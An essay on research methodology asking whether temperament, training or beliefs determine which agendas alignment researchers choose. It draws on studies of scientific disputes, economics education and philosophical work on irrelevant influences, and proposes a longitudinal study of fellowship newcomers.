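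David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) tested whether age affected British scientists' acceptance of evolution in the decade after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Hektoen International reports that the study followed 78 scientists and found that age had no influence, but other summaries report that those who rejected evolution were about ten years older on average. These accounts are easier to reconcile given that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance.

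Suppose, for example, that a quarter of scientists reject a theory, that they are on average ten years older than the rest, and that ages within each group have a standard deviation of 14 years. Age then explains only about 9% of the variation in acceptance, because the two groups' ages overlap widely. A later study of geologists found that older ones had accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. Planck's principle has received little support in tests of this kind.

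Frank Sulloway argued in *Born to Rebel* (1996) that firstborn children tend to side with their parents and defend the status quo, while younger siblings have to find another role in the family and become more open to radical ideas. The Wilson Quarterly's *Abel Strikes Back* reports that he spent 25 years collecting biographical information on 3,890 participants in 28 scientific revolutions. If he was right, birth order could help predict which side a scientist would take in a dispute.

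Sulloway also relied on psychological studies of birth order. Cécile Ernst and Jules Angst reviewed these in 1983 and concluded that most were worthless, because they didn't control for family size or social class, and that the rest showed almost no effect. Sulloway went back to the studies that had proper controls and found a clear pattern in his favour. Harris counted the same studies again in *Birth Order* and found a weaker pattern.

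| Outcome in Harris's recount | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supports Sulloway | 52 | 29% |
| Opposite to his prediction | 13 | 7% |
| No difference | 109 | 61% |
| Unclear | 5 | 3% |

Fifty-two against 13 is still lopsided, but the findings aren't independent, since five of the 52 come from one group of 104 male college students. When parents or siblings did the rating, most findings supported Sulloway, but only about a quarter of the others did. Older and younger siblings may well behave differently at home but not in a laboratory.

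Critics also attacked Sulloway's historical data. Marginal Revolution's *Born to Sue?* (2004) described two critiques in the journal *Politics and the Life Sciences* as devastating. One was by Fred Townsend, who had tried to reconstruct parts of Sulloway's research. When Townsend wrote to ask for data, Sulloway called him an "ill-informed crank", according to East Bay Express. Julia Rohrer and colleagues (2015) later studied more than 20,000 people in three countries and found that birth order had no lasting effect on personality, apart from a very small one on self-reported intellect.

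Sulloway replied to evidence from personality tests by arguing that everyone is open to some things, and that a general question about openness to new ideas misses what matters. The naturalist Louis Agassiz, for example, championed the radical theory of ice ages and then used it as an argument against evolution. A personality questionnaire for alignment researchers could have the same problem, since a theorist may be very open to strange mathematics but quite closed to the idea that talking to a model could be useful.

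The failure of Sulloway's thesis is only weak evidence against temperament as a predictor, because he used birth order as a proxy for temperament and it was the link between the two that did not hold up.

### When a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested another version of Planck's idea. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They matched the small subfields in which each scientist had recently published with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

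They then compared how the two sets changed. If publications fell by 10% in the subfields whose star survived and by only 2% in those whose star died, output in the second set would be about 9% higher than we would otherwise expect (0.98 / 0.90 ≈ 1.09). Comparing changes removes trends that affect both sets.

After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield. Everyone else published 8.6% more, including about 38% more papers that ended up in the top 1% for citations. Most of the newcomers had worked in other fields. Their papers addressed the subfield's central topics but drew more on ideas from outside it.

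The stars had not obviously been keeping outsiders out. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on the government panels that review grants, and another three had edited journals. The effect was larger when the star was more eminent, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so prominent.

This supports the view that the people around a researcher affect what they work on. The outsiders could have had the same skills and ideas a year earlier, but they entered only after the star died. It also shows that a subfield can change direction without anyone in it changing their mind, because different people start doing the work. We can't tell from the study whether the newcomers used different methods because of temperament or training. Their papers did not generally overturn earlier work, so these were not revolutions of the kind Planck had in mind.

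Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Some alignment agendas depend heavily on one founder, as many life-science laboratories do, but we don't know whether outsiders avoid an agenda because of who leads it.

### Disputes that nobody remembers

All three disputes over method were bitter, but historians probably wouldn't have written so much about them otherwise. Suppose that evidence settles 80 of 100 such disputes within a couple of years and the other 20 drag on for decades. If historians write about 2 of the short disputes and 15 of the long ones, 15 of the 17 famous disputes (88%) are long, compared with 20% of all disputes. Someone who knew only the famous ones would conclude that scientists hardly ever respond to evidence.

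The choice of cases also depends on when historians were writing. Shan notes that two histories of genetics published in 1965 don't mention the controversy between Mendelians and biometricians. Historians began to study it seriously only in the 1970s, when many of them were interested in how social factors influence science. Their accounts closely resemble the memoir of Reginald Punnett, one of Bateson's allies, who thought Bateson had won the 1904 debate completely.

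Stories also become more dramatic with retelling. In Davis's account of that debate, the exasperated chairman announces, "Let them fight it out!" But according to a report from the time, which Shan quotes, he remarked that the debate had been of much value.

This bias exaggerates the role of temperament more than that of any other factor. People who are quarrelling write angry letters, and biographers keep them. Weldon's joke about being crushed looks like an omen only because we know the friendship ended. Had Weldon and Bateson agreed in 1902, nobody would quote it. People like Yule and Darbishire, who thought both sides could be right, tend to get little attention or be assigned to one of the camps. A history of alignment written from its most heated forum threads would have the same fault. It would include John Wentworth's attack on nearly the whole field and leave out researchers who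 combine theory and experiments without arguing about it.

### What alignment has in common with them

Alignment's approaches may turn out to be complementary, as they did in the dispute over heredity. Researchers already study reward-seeking with both experiments and toy models, much as Yule wanted biologists to combine their two approaches in 1902. Like mathematics in the 1920s, alignment has venues whose gatekeepers could in principle exclude one side, though nobody has done anything like what Hilbert did in 1928. Alignment funding is concentrated, as AI funding was in the 1960s, so an approach could seem refuted when it had only run short of money.

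The table compares the features that matter most for how a dispute ends.

| | Heredity | Proof | Neural networks | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that could settle it | Correlations between relatives | A theorem about what proofs can do | Scores on a shared test | No agreed test for systems beyond today's |
| Time from open dispute to that evidence | 14 years (1904–1918) | 9 years (1921–1930) | 43 years (1969–2012) | Perhaps only a few years available |
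| Cost of backing the wrong method | Slower progress | Slower progress | Slower progress | Possibly irreversible |

ImageNet could settle an argument because people had already labelled the photographs with the correct answers. Alignment researchers have no equivalent labels for a model that may behave well only when it detects a test. Tom cares most about whether a method works on a system far more capable than people, and nobody can test that until such a system exists.

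Smaller questions within alignment do have decisive tests. ARC can check whether its estimates beat sampling, and Ines can check whether the o3 result appears in other models. A theorem could rule out some kinds of guarantee, as Gödel's did in 1931, and formal researchers would probably accept it as quickly as von Neumann accepted Gödel's. Experimenters might not care, as most mathematicians went on with their work after Gödel's result.

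Alignment's deadline is the bigger difference. Biologists could wait for Fisher, and computer scientists could be wrong about neural networks for four decades, because both fields were still there to correct the mistake. If the shorter forecasts for advanced AI are right, alignment researchers have less time than any of these disputes took. Planck's mechanism would then be far too slow, since very few of today's researchers will retire or die before the question is settled. Either current alignment researchers would have to change their methods, or newcomers and AI systems would have to do the work that established researchers won't.

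## How to tell temperament, training and beliefs apart

Newcomers to alignment are also the best people to study, because researchers can measure their traits and beliefs before alignment work changes them, which is no longer possible with established researchers. Suppose 40 of 100 mathematics graduates in the field do formal work, compared with 10 of 100 people with other degrees. Perhaps 80 of the mathematicians and 20 of the others liked proofs before university, half of those who did went on to do formal work, and the degree made no difference. Or perhaps the two groups began with the same tastes, and studying mathematics raised the share doing formal work from 10% to 40%.

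The first history involves only selection and the second only a training effect, but a survey taken today would find the same numbers in both. Asking people about their current tastes doesn't help, since a mathematics degree can create a taste for proofs. Sulik and colleagues held psychologists' areas and methods constant, but they measured traits and work at the same time, so they couldn't tell which came first.

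Researchers can better separate temperament from training by measuring the same people before and after their training, or by comparing people who got different training for reasons unrelated to their tastes. Economists have tried both, partly to learn whether their own courses make students selfish.

### Economics students

Many economic models assume that people pursue their own interests. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) tested whether students who learn these models cooperate less, using a prisoner's dilemma played for real money. Two players each chose to cooperate or defect. Each got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the other got nothing, so defecting paid more whatever the other player did. Economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%.

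Frank and colleagues looked for a training effect by comparing younger and older students only in games where players could not promise to cooperate.

| Share who defected | First two years of college | Last two years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics majors | 73.7% | 70.0% |
| Other students | 53.7% | 40.2% |
| Gap | 20.0 points | 29.8 points |

About two thirds of the later gap was already there in the first two years, which suggests a good deal of selection, although the younger majors had probably taken some economics by then. The other ten points could be a training effect. But the older and younger students were different people, so the gap could also have grown because the most cooperative economics majors switched to other subjects halfway through.

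Frank and colleagues therefore also questioned the same students in both September and December, asking, for example, how likely they would be to return a lost envelope containing $100. Two groups were taking introductory economics and another was taking astronomy. A game theorist who stressed how the need to survive can work against cooperation taught one economics class, and a specialist in the economy of Maoist China taught the other. The game theorist's students were the most likely to give less honest answers in December than in September, followed by the other economics students and then the astronomy students.

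Students chose their instructors, which is the study's weak point. The two economics classes gave almost the same answers in September, but students who sign up with a game theorist may still be easier for a game theorist to persuade. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, also objected that what students say and how they play games may not match what they do in real life.

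Frank and colleagues asked one question that would be useful in alignment. Economics students might defect only because they expect others to, so the researchers asked what students would do if they were certain their partner would cooperate. Of 31 students in an advanced economics course, 58% said they would defect, compared with 34% of other students, a gap that different beliefs about the partner can't explain.

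*Selection or indoctrination* (Bauman and Rose, 2011) used records of real donations. When students at the University of Washington registered for classes each quarter, the website asked whether they wanted to give $3 to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 to a group that lobbied for affordable tuition. The records covered 8,743 students between 1999 and 2002 (Bauman, 2011, *The Dismal Education*). In a typical quarter, about 5% of economics majors gave to WashPIRG, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. For the tuition group, the figures were 10% and almost 15%.

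Bauman and Rose had records of when each student took economics, so they could compare a student's giving before and after. Future economics majors gave less than other students before taking any economics classes, and the classes did not significantly change their giving. Students who took economics but majored in something else gave less afterwards. This suggests selection among the majors and a training effect among the non-majors. If alignment works similarly, ten weeks with a theorist might change a visiting engineer more than a mathematician who was already moving toward theory.

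The weakness here is that refusing to donate isn't always selfish. The blog Offsetting Behaviour argued that someone can refuse to fund WashPIRG because they think its campaigns do harm. The paper concedes part of this, accepting that economics training might reduce giving to WashPIRG by making students better educated, not more selfish. Bauman quotes the passage on his website, Stand-Up Economist. A course can change people's beliefs or their character, and a record of what they did afterwards may look the same in both cases. A list of former fellows who now do theory would have the same limitation.

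### Judges at a beachside hotel

A cleaner test comes from people trained well into their careers. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute taught US federal judges a two-week economics course, which 40% of federal judges had attended by 1990. For about the first decade, the course usually had more applicants than places, and the organisers admitted judges in the order they applied, so exactly when a judge attended was partly luck.

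*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compares each judge's decisions before and after the course, then compares that change with the change over the same years among colleagues on the same court who attended at other times. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between judges, including temperament, and of any trend that affected the whole court. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so judges could not pick different cases after the course.

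After attending, appeal judges used more economic language in their opinions, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and voted against labour and environmental regulators 16 to 17 percentage points more often. Trial judges sent a larger share of convicted defendants to prison, by about 6 percentage points, and their sentences were about 19.6% longer. The rise in prison sentences was smaller for drug crimes and could have been chance. Milton Friedman, one of the lecturers, wanted to legalise drugs, so the judges may have absorbed particular arguments and not just become harsher.

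Federal judges hold their jobs for life, so new employers or funders can't explain these changes. This is good evidence that a short course can affect professional judgement by itself. But the judges took up the concepts of economics without its quantitative tools, and did not start using more statistical language. This suggests that a short programme in alignment might change how people argue sooner than it changes their methods.

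Ash and colleagues left out judges who never attended the course, because those judges already differed from the rest, so we don't know how an unwilling judge would have responded. In most versions of the analysis, votes on regulators were already changing during the three years before the course, so some judges may have signed up because their views were shifting. The comparison also works only for the first few years, because the judges they were compared with soon took the course too, and the effect on language seems to have faded. People can pursue an alignment agenda for years, so a short-lived training effect might not change which one they choose.

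### Teachers whom students didn't choose

The ideal way to isolate a mentor's effect would be to assign doctoral students to supervisors at random, but universities hardly ever do this. The nearest evidence is about politics. In *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026) used student transcripts from a large public university in the United States. Students there tended to end up with instructors who shared their politics. But students who need a particular course often have to take it with whoever is teaching it that term, so the researchers compared students who took the same course with different instructors.

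Baum and colleagues estimate that taking about three more courses with Democratic instructors lowered a student's chance of being a Democrat by 0.4 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A simple survey could still have found that students resembled their instructors politically, because like-minded people had found each other. Researchers may resemble their mentors for the same reason.

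A paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does studying economics and business make students more conservative?* (2025) used surveys of about 300,000 students at 500 US colleges. It concludes that, compared with natural sciences, economics and business move students to the right, while humanities and social sciences move them to the left. If this and the earlier finding are both right, what students study influences them more than their teachers' opinions do. Alignment mentors usually set the subject too, by choosing the problems their fellows work on, so they could have a larger effect than ordinary lecturers.

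### A study of newcomers

A team studying alignment could combine the best parts of these designs. It would first measure the traits of everyone who applies to a group of fellowships, before anyone decides on their applications. Mentors would never see the answers, since applicants would otherwise be tempted to describe themselves to suit each track.

Including rejected applicants matters because selection can make unrelated qualities seem opposed. For example, if a programme admits people who are either excellent at mathematics or unusually persistent, most of its fellows who are weak at mathematics will be persistent, even if the two qualities are unrelated among applicants.

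The team should choose a few traits in advance to avoid the many chance correlations that made AE Studio's survey hard to interpret. Some earlier evidence supports choosing tolerance of ambiguity, spatial imagery and interest in numbers. The team should also test applicants' mathematics and programming, record their degrees and previous jobs, and ask how much they depend on the fellowship's money.

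Applicants would then give probabilities for the main factual questions, such as whether dangerous failures will appear early enough to study and whether lessons from them will carry over to stronger systems. They would also say what they would work on if they knew that failures would appear early, a version of the question that Frank and colleagues asked economics students. If Ines and Tom give the same answer, their beliefs probably explain most of their disagreement. If Tom still chooses theory, the reason may be taste or skill. Since people often misjudge which beliefs their choices depend on, the team would have to check these answers against what applicants later do.

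The next step is to assign people to mentors. Few mentors would accept a complete lottery, but they might accept one for close calls. If a theorist and an experimenter each have one place left and would be happy with either of two applicants, and the applicants would be happy with either mentor, a coin toss could decide who goes where. After enough coin tosses, the people assigned to theorists and to experimenters would have similar traits, skills and beliefs on average. Any lasting difference in their work would then be an effect of training. Many MATS fellows already go to mentors they did not rank first.

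If Tom refused to work with an experimenter, the lottery would miss people like him. The people who did take part would probably be unusually flexible, which could make training look more powerful than it is for everyone else. The judges study has a similar limit because it covers only judges who wanted to attend.

Finally, the team would follow everyone for several years. Each year, coders who don't know a person's traits or mentor would estimate how much of their research was formal, empirical or conceptual. Participants would report the jobs and grants offered to them, say which agendas they find promising, and answer the questions about traits and beliefs again. The team would also need to track people who leave the field. If impatient theorists tend to quit, the remaining theorists will be more patient on average, even if patience never led anyone to choose theory.

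### When temperament works through beliefs

Temperament could lead Tom to theory in several ways. He might study mathematics because he likes tidy explanations, and later find that theorists are the people who want to hire him. The same taste might make him more receptive to arguments that AI will improve in a sudden leap, which might lead him to doubt the value of experiments. Or he might have the same degree, skills and beliefs as Ines but prefer spending his days on proofs.

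Working on an agenda can also change a researcher's temperament and beliefs. Someone who joined a theoretical group because it made the only offer may come to enjoy theory and believe that it is what matters. Measuring traits and beliefs before a fellowship rules out the fellowship as their cause, but an earlier degree could still have shaped them.

When temperament affects the choice of agenda through beliefs, its effect is easy to misread. Suppose 100 newcomers have a strong taste for tidy explanations and 100 have a weak one. In the first group, 60 doubt that failures will appear early, compared with 30 in the second. In both groups, half of the doubters take up theory, as do a tenth of the others.

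| | Doubters | Doubters who do theory | Others | Others who do theory | Total who do theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong taste | 60 | 30 | 40 | 4 | 34 |
| Weak taste | 30 | 15 | 70 | 7 | 22 |

Controlling for beliefs hides any effect that taste has through them. Among people with the same beliefs, taste seems to make no difference, because half of the doubters and a tenth of the others do theory in both rows. But if taste caused the doubt, it led 12 more people in every 100 to do theory.

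One remedy is to report the link between early traits and later work both with and without controlling for beliefs. In the example, the estimate would be 12 percentage points without the control and zero with it.

Even then, the second figure could mislead. Suppose having theorists as friends also makes people doubt experiments, and separately helps them get theoretical jobs. Doubters with a weak taste for tidy explanations are less likely to have got their doubts from their temperament, so they will more often have such friends. They could then do more theory than doubters with a strong taste, and temperament would seem to put people off it. The team could reduce this problem by recording who applicants' friends and colleagues are, but it can't measure everything that affects both beliefs and careers.

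An experiment on beliefs would help more. The team could give a random half of the applicants a thorough course on the evidence about early failures and see whether their agendas change. A two-week course would be a fairer test than Field's short reading passages.

### Comparing forecasts

To measure how much each factor improves prediction, the team would build several forecasting models from one year's newcomers and test them on the next year's, since a model can fit the data it was built on and still forecast badly for new people. The simplest model uses only the base rate. If 30% of newcomers end up doing formal work, it gives everyone a 30% chance. The other models add people's beliefs, training or traits.

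A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score. One takes the gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 for formal work, 0 for anything else), squares it, and averages the results. Lower is better. The base-rate model scores

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

The other scores in this table are invented to show how a comparison might look.

| What the model uses | Score on new people | Reduction from base rate |
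|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.210 | – |
| Beliefs | 0.185 | 12% |
| Beliefs and training | 0.160 | 24% |
| Beliefs, training and traits | 0.158 | 25% |
| Traits only | 0.200 | 5% |

Traits alone improve the forecast by 5%, but adding them after beliefs and training improves it by only about 1%, because most of what traits predict overlaps with what the other two predict. That overlap counts toward whichever factor is added first, so the team should report results for all six possible orders.

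### How many people it would take

Researchers commonly plan a study to have 80% power at the 5% level. This means that if the link is real, they have an 80% chance of finding a correlation that would turn up less than 5% of the time by luck alone. The number of people needed for a correlation r is about

n = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.2, z is 0.2027 and the required sample is 194 people. For r = 0.1, the required sample is 783, so halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of people needed. A sample of 125, the size of AE Studio's, can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.25 or more.

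Studies that use noisy questionnaires need more participants. With a measure as unreliable as the tolerance of ambiguity scale, a true correlation of 0.2 would look like 0.16, and detecting it would take about 310 people.

The lottery needs a similar number. With 97 people assigned to theorists and 97 to experimenters, the team could reliably detect a difference as large as 60% versus 40% in the share who later do formal work. If only one fellow in five took part in the lottery, the team would need 970 fellows to get those 194 people.

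About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, judging by the staff and publications of some 70 organisations. At the recent growth rate of about 21% a year, there would be roughly 730 in 2026, not all of them working on alignment. Even if all of them answered a survey, the sample would be too small to reliably detect a correlation of 0.1, at least if the aim is to predict what future researchers will do and not only to describe the present ones.

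Earlier counts turned out too low, so the real number of researchers could be 50% to 100% higher. But most researchers don't answer surveys. If 10% of 730 people responded, about the rate O'Brien and colleagues got, the survey could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.32 or more.

Newcomers are easier to find. Organisers of AI safety research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete them in 2026, so 783 people would be about a third of one year's fellows. A programme the size of MATS could reach 194 people in two cohorts if nobody dropped out, or in three if a quarter did. Reaching 783 would take it seven or eight cohorts, so several programmes would have to cooperate.

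Finding enough time may be harder than finding enough participants. A study that recruited people in 2027 and followed them for three years would finish in 2030. If advanced AI arrives as soon as Christiano and some others think it might, the team should also publish results after one year, when it could at least compare participants' first jobs.

### Which results would favour which explanation

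All three explanations are flexible enough to fit almost any result after the fact, so the team should publish its predictions before it collects any data.

| Explanation | Results in its favour | Results against it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperament | Traits measured before entry predict later agendas, even among people with the same degree. People whom the lottery sends to an unsuitable mentor drift back to work that suits them. | Traits measured before entry predict almost nothing, even without controls. |
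| Training and workplaces | Years later, people whom the lottery sent to theorists do far more formal work than people it sent to experimenters, whatever their traits. | The two groups do the same kinds of work soon after leaving their mentors. |
| Beliefs | Beliefs measured before entry predict later agendas. When people change their minds on a crux, they change methods, even without a new job. | People revise their beliefs sharply but keep their methods, although they are just as good at the alternative. |

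A gifted theorist may be right to keep doing theory after their beliefs change, so the team would need its skill tests to interpret the results on beliefs.

It should also specify how small a correlation would count as "almost nothing". Suppose 200 people took part and a trait correlated with formal work at 0.05. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.19, which includes the largest correlation between a trait and a view in the survey of psychologists. With 783 people, the interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.12, which would rule out a correlation that large. Reporting the smaller study's result as evidence against temperament would therefore be a mistake.

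## Whether a temperament effect would discredit anyone's agenda

Suppose such a study found that traits measured before people entered the field predicted their agendas well. A critic could then tell Tom that he believes in theory only because he likes tidy proofs. Tom might answer that this is the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by its origin rather than the reasons for it. If Tom proves a theorem and a proof checker accepts it, his liking for theorems has no bearing on whether it is true.

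Sometimes the cause of a belief is also a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. By contrast, a taste for tidy proofs might cause Tom to doubt that dangerous failures will appear early, but it is no evidence about when they will.

Tom's answer is a weaker reply to that doubt than to doubts about his theorem. A proof checker can't confirm a forecast, so anyone who relies on Tom's is relying partly on his judgement. If his tastes distort that judgement, people have a reason to trust the forecast less.

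### Oxford and Harvard

In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a lecture published in 2000, the philosopher G. A. Cohen described facing this problem in his own career. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work, mainly because moving from Montreal to Europe sounded more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. Philosophers at Oxford relied on a distinction between analytic truths, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. "All bachelors are irritable" would be a synthetic truth if it were true. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. O. Quine, had argued that no truths are analytic.

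Cohen enjoyed using the distinction but did not want to dismiss Quine for that reason, so he worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were bad. But most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard rejected the distinction, and he couldn't believe this was a coincidence. If he had gone to Harvard, he would probably have rejected it too, after thinking just as carefully.

Upbringing doesn't always undermine a belief in this way. A person who believes that the earth is round might have believed it was flat if flat-earthers had raised them, but they can point to overwhelming evidence that it is round. Cohen thought it irrational to prefer a belief to its rival without being able to say that one's grounds for it are better, and he could not say that his were better than those of an equally careful Harvard graduate. By this standard, a great many political, religious and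 theoretical beliefs that we normally consider reasonable would be irrational, and he was not sure whether his argument was sound.

One objection Cohen considered concerns taste. The philosopher Brian Barry imagined two people who see the same play and agree about its strengths and weaknesses, but disagree about how good it is because different features impress them. Neither seems irrational. Cohen replied that each can comfortably keep their view if they think they are the better judge, but that it becomes odd for them to keep disagreeing if both attribute the disagreement to their backgrounds.

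Ines and Tom are in much the same position, since they agree that the o3 experiment is sound but disagree about how much it matters. If the study convinced them that temperament alone explained their disagreement, Cohen's standard would be a problem for both of them, regardless of how popular either agenda was.

### When a cause should lower confidence

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, proposes a rule that would require people to revise fewer beliefs. Under this rule, people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or the arguments for it, and being mistaken includes being biased, unreliable or overconfident.

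She illustrates the rule with an invented experiment. People watch a video and then read data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients. Afterwards the experimenters reveal that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that pushed them towards one reading of the data. A participant who found the data convincing now has about a 50% chance of having been in that half. They can't argue that they must have been in the other half because pet therapy works and they believe it does, since this assumes what is in doubt. The experimenters could conceivably have been exposed to hidden cues too, but they have no evidence of it and need not worry.

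By this rule Cohen probably should have become less confident. He considered Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers, so he had no independent reason to think that the mistake was Harvard's. He would have had such a reason if Quine had been so charismatic that his students adopted his views uncritically, while A. J. Ayer, his Oxford counterpart, had been dull. Cohen could then have trusted his own training more without assuming anything about analytic truths.

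White doubts that the causes of beliefs matter in themselves. According to Vavova, he thinks worries about those causes get their force from something else, such as disagreement from other intelligent people. He warns that if we had to independently establish our own reliability, we would end up doubting almost everything. Vavova replies that her rule applies only when people have evidence that they are unreliable. She adds that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but the beliefs would still be suspect. Similarly, if nearly all alignment researchers shared a taste for dramatic arguments, it could mislead all of them, and a study comparing them with each other would find no effect.

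Some philosophers think that two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence, for example because one cares most about simplicity and the other about explanatory power. Temperament could explain those priorities without making anyone irrational. Vavova replies that people can still break their own standards. Tom dismisses experiments because their results may not carry over to stronger systems, so he should also ask whether ARC's results on simple networks will carry over. If Ines dismisses theory for its lack of contact with real models, she should ask how closely short programming tasks resemble the situations that worry her.

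### How large a correction

An example with invented numbers shows what the rule could require of Ines and Tom. Suppose researchers' estimates of the chance that dangerous failures will appear early have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Suppose also that a taste for proofs correlates with lower estimates (r = −0.18, the size of the largest link between a trait and a view among the psychologists). If Tom's taste for proofs is two standard deviations above average, people like him will give estimates about 7 points below average (0.18 × 2 × 20). To correct for this, he could raise his estimate from 10% to 17%. If Ines's taste for proofs is two standard deviations below average, she could lower her estimate from 70% to 63%.

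In the earlier example, someone equally good at theory and experiments should run experiments if they put the chance of early failures above 14%. If Tom is equally good at both, the correction would be just enough to make him switch. If he is three times as good at theory, the threshold is 71% and he should carry on as before. Ines should carry on in either case. A correlation this weak changes the right choice only for people who were already close to their threshold.

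The calculation also assumes that the trait is only a source of bias and that the average researcher is about right. People who enjoy proofs may have noticed real weaknesses that others missed in experiments. If so, Tom's correction would make his estimate worse. As Vavova says, people generally can't correct for an influence without knowing how it has affected them.

She also points out that a fact can be relevant to one belief and irrelevant to another. Tom's taste for proofs bears on how well he will do as a theorist, but not on when failures will appear. He can therefore consider it when judging his personal fit while trying to keep it out of his forecasts.

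Evidence of bias will often be worrying but too weak to justify giving up a belief. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "grey cases" and argues that they give people a reason to act on the worry. For example, Tom could spend a month trying to reproduce the o3 result, and Ines could spend one working on one of ARC's estimation problems. Each could write down beforehand what would change their mind.

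### Why a field may want both

A mixture of temperaments might also be good for alignment research as a whole, even if it distorts some people's beliefs. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes an imaginary community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that X-ray photographs are more promising than guesswork with toy models, so they all use X-rays. Each chemist's choice is sensible, but only guesswork could have solved this molecule, and the problem remains unsolved because nobody tried it.

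He also gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be large enough to move continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, even if du Toit was being unreasonable at the time.

This argument applies to what people work on, not what they believe. Someone can work on the agenda they consider second best because enough others are working on the one they think is best, much as Christiano does. But Tom can't cite the field's need for theorists as evidence that theory will succeed.

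### Ten researchers and two agendas

The value of a backup agenda depends on how quickly the benefit of adding researchers declines. Suppose ten researchers can choose between agendas A and B. With n people working on it, A succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.8^n), and B with probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.8^n). Kitcher used this form, among others. Each additional person adds 20% less than the one before, and A is twice as likely to succeed as B with the same number of people.

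If the agendas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the chance that both fail. For an 8 to 2 split, this is 1 − (1 − 0.499) × (1 − 0.108), or about 0.553.

| People on A | People on B | Chance A succeeds | Chance B succeeds | Chance at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.536 | 0 | 0.536 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.519 | 0.060 | 0.548 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.499 | 0.108 | 0.553 |
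| 7 | 3 | 0.474 | 0.146 | 0.551 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.403 | 0.202 | 0.524 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.268 | 0.268 |

Moving two people to B lowers A's chance of success by less than 4 percentage points, because the ninth and tenth people were adding little. It gives B an almost 11% chance of success, which is useful in the half of cases where A fails. The net gain is a little under 2 points. An even split is worse than having everyone on A.

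The gain from splitting researchers between two agendas depends heavily on whether the agendas would fail together. Kitcher assumed, to simplify the mathematics, that at most one method can succeed. Under that assumption, the best split, 7 to 3, raises the chance of success from 0.54 to 0.62. If the same unexpected problem would make both agendas fail, B adds very little as a backup. If Christiano is right that fixes that adjust training could all fail together, a second agenda of that kind would be a poorer backup than a theoretical one.

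The figures in the table also depend on people recognising a success, which alignment researchers may be unable to do. If nobody could tell which agenda had worked, developers would presumably rely on A's methods, because they wouldn't know when to switch to B's as a backup. Moving two people to B would then lower the chance that the methods in use worked, from 0.54 to 0.50.

### Giving up too early

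Unlike the ten researchers, who choose only once, real researchers see results as they work and can abandon a good approach too soon. In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman gave an example from medicine. A 1954 study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach. The study used a stain that doesn't show the relevant species well, but it convinced most researchers to stop considering that bacteria might cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea about 30 years later, and they won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that bacteria are the main cause.

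Zollman modelled researchers as gamblers choosing between two slot machines, one that pays out 50% of the time and one that pays out 49.9%. Each round, every researcher makes 1,000 plays on the machine they think is better, then learns from their own results and their neighbours'. After a run of bad luck, the whole group can drop the better machine, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Groups did better when each person saw only two neighbours' results than when everyone saw all the results.

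Stubbornness could also protect a group from giving up on a method too early. Suppose two people both think a method works half the time, but one holds this belief as if they had seen 10 trials and the other as if they had seen 1,000. The method then works twice in 10 new trials. The first person's estimate falls to 35% (7 out of 20), while the more stubborn person's falls only to 49.7% (502 out of 1,010). In groups of very stubborn people, sharing all results worked best, because nobody gave up early and everyone eventually followed the evidence. But when very stubborn people saw few of each other's results, many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that diversity is valuable only if it is temporary.

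Personality plays an even more obvious part in other models. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulated mavericks, who avoid approaches that others have tried, and followers, who stick to them. The mavericks made the followers more productive, and mixed groups worked best in many kinds of research.

Critics have shown that these results depend on the settings. Zollman's two machines differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. When the difference is larger, nearly every group finds the better machine, and restricting what people see mostly slows them down. Researchers seldom know beforehand which situation they are in. Too much stubbornness can also split a community permanently, and an inferior method can do harm while people keep using it.

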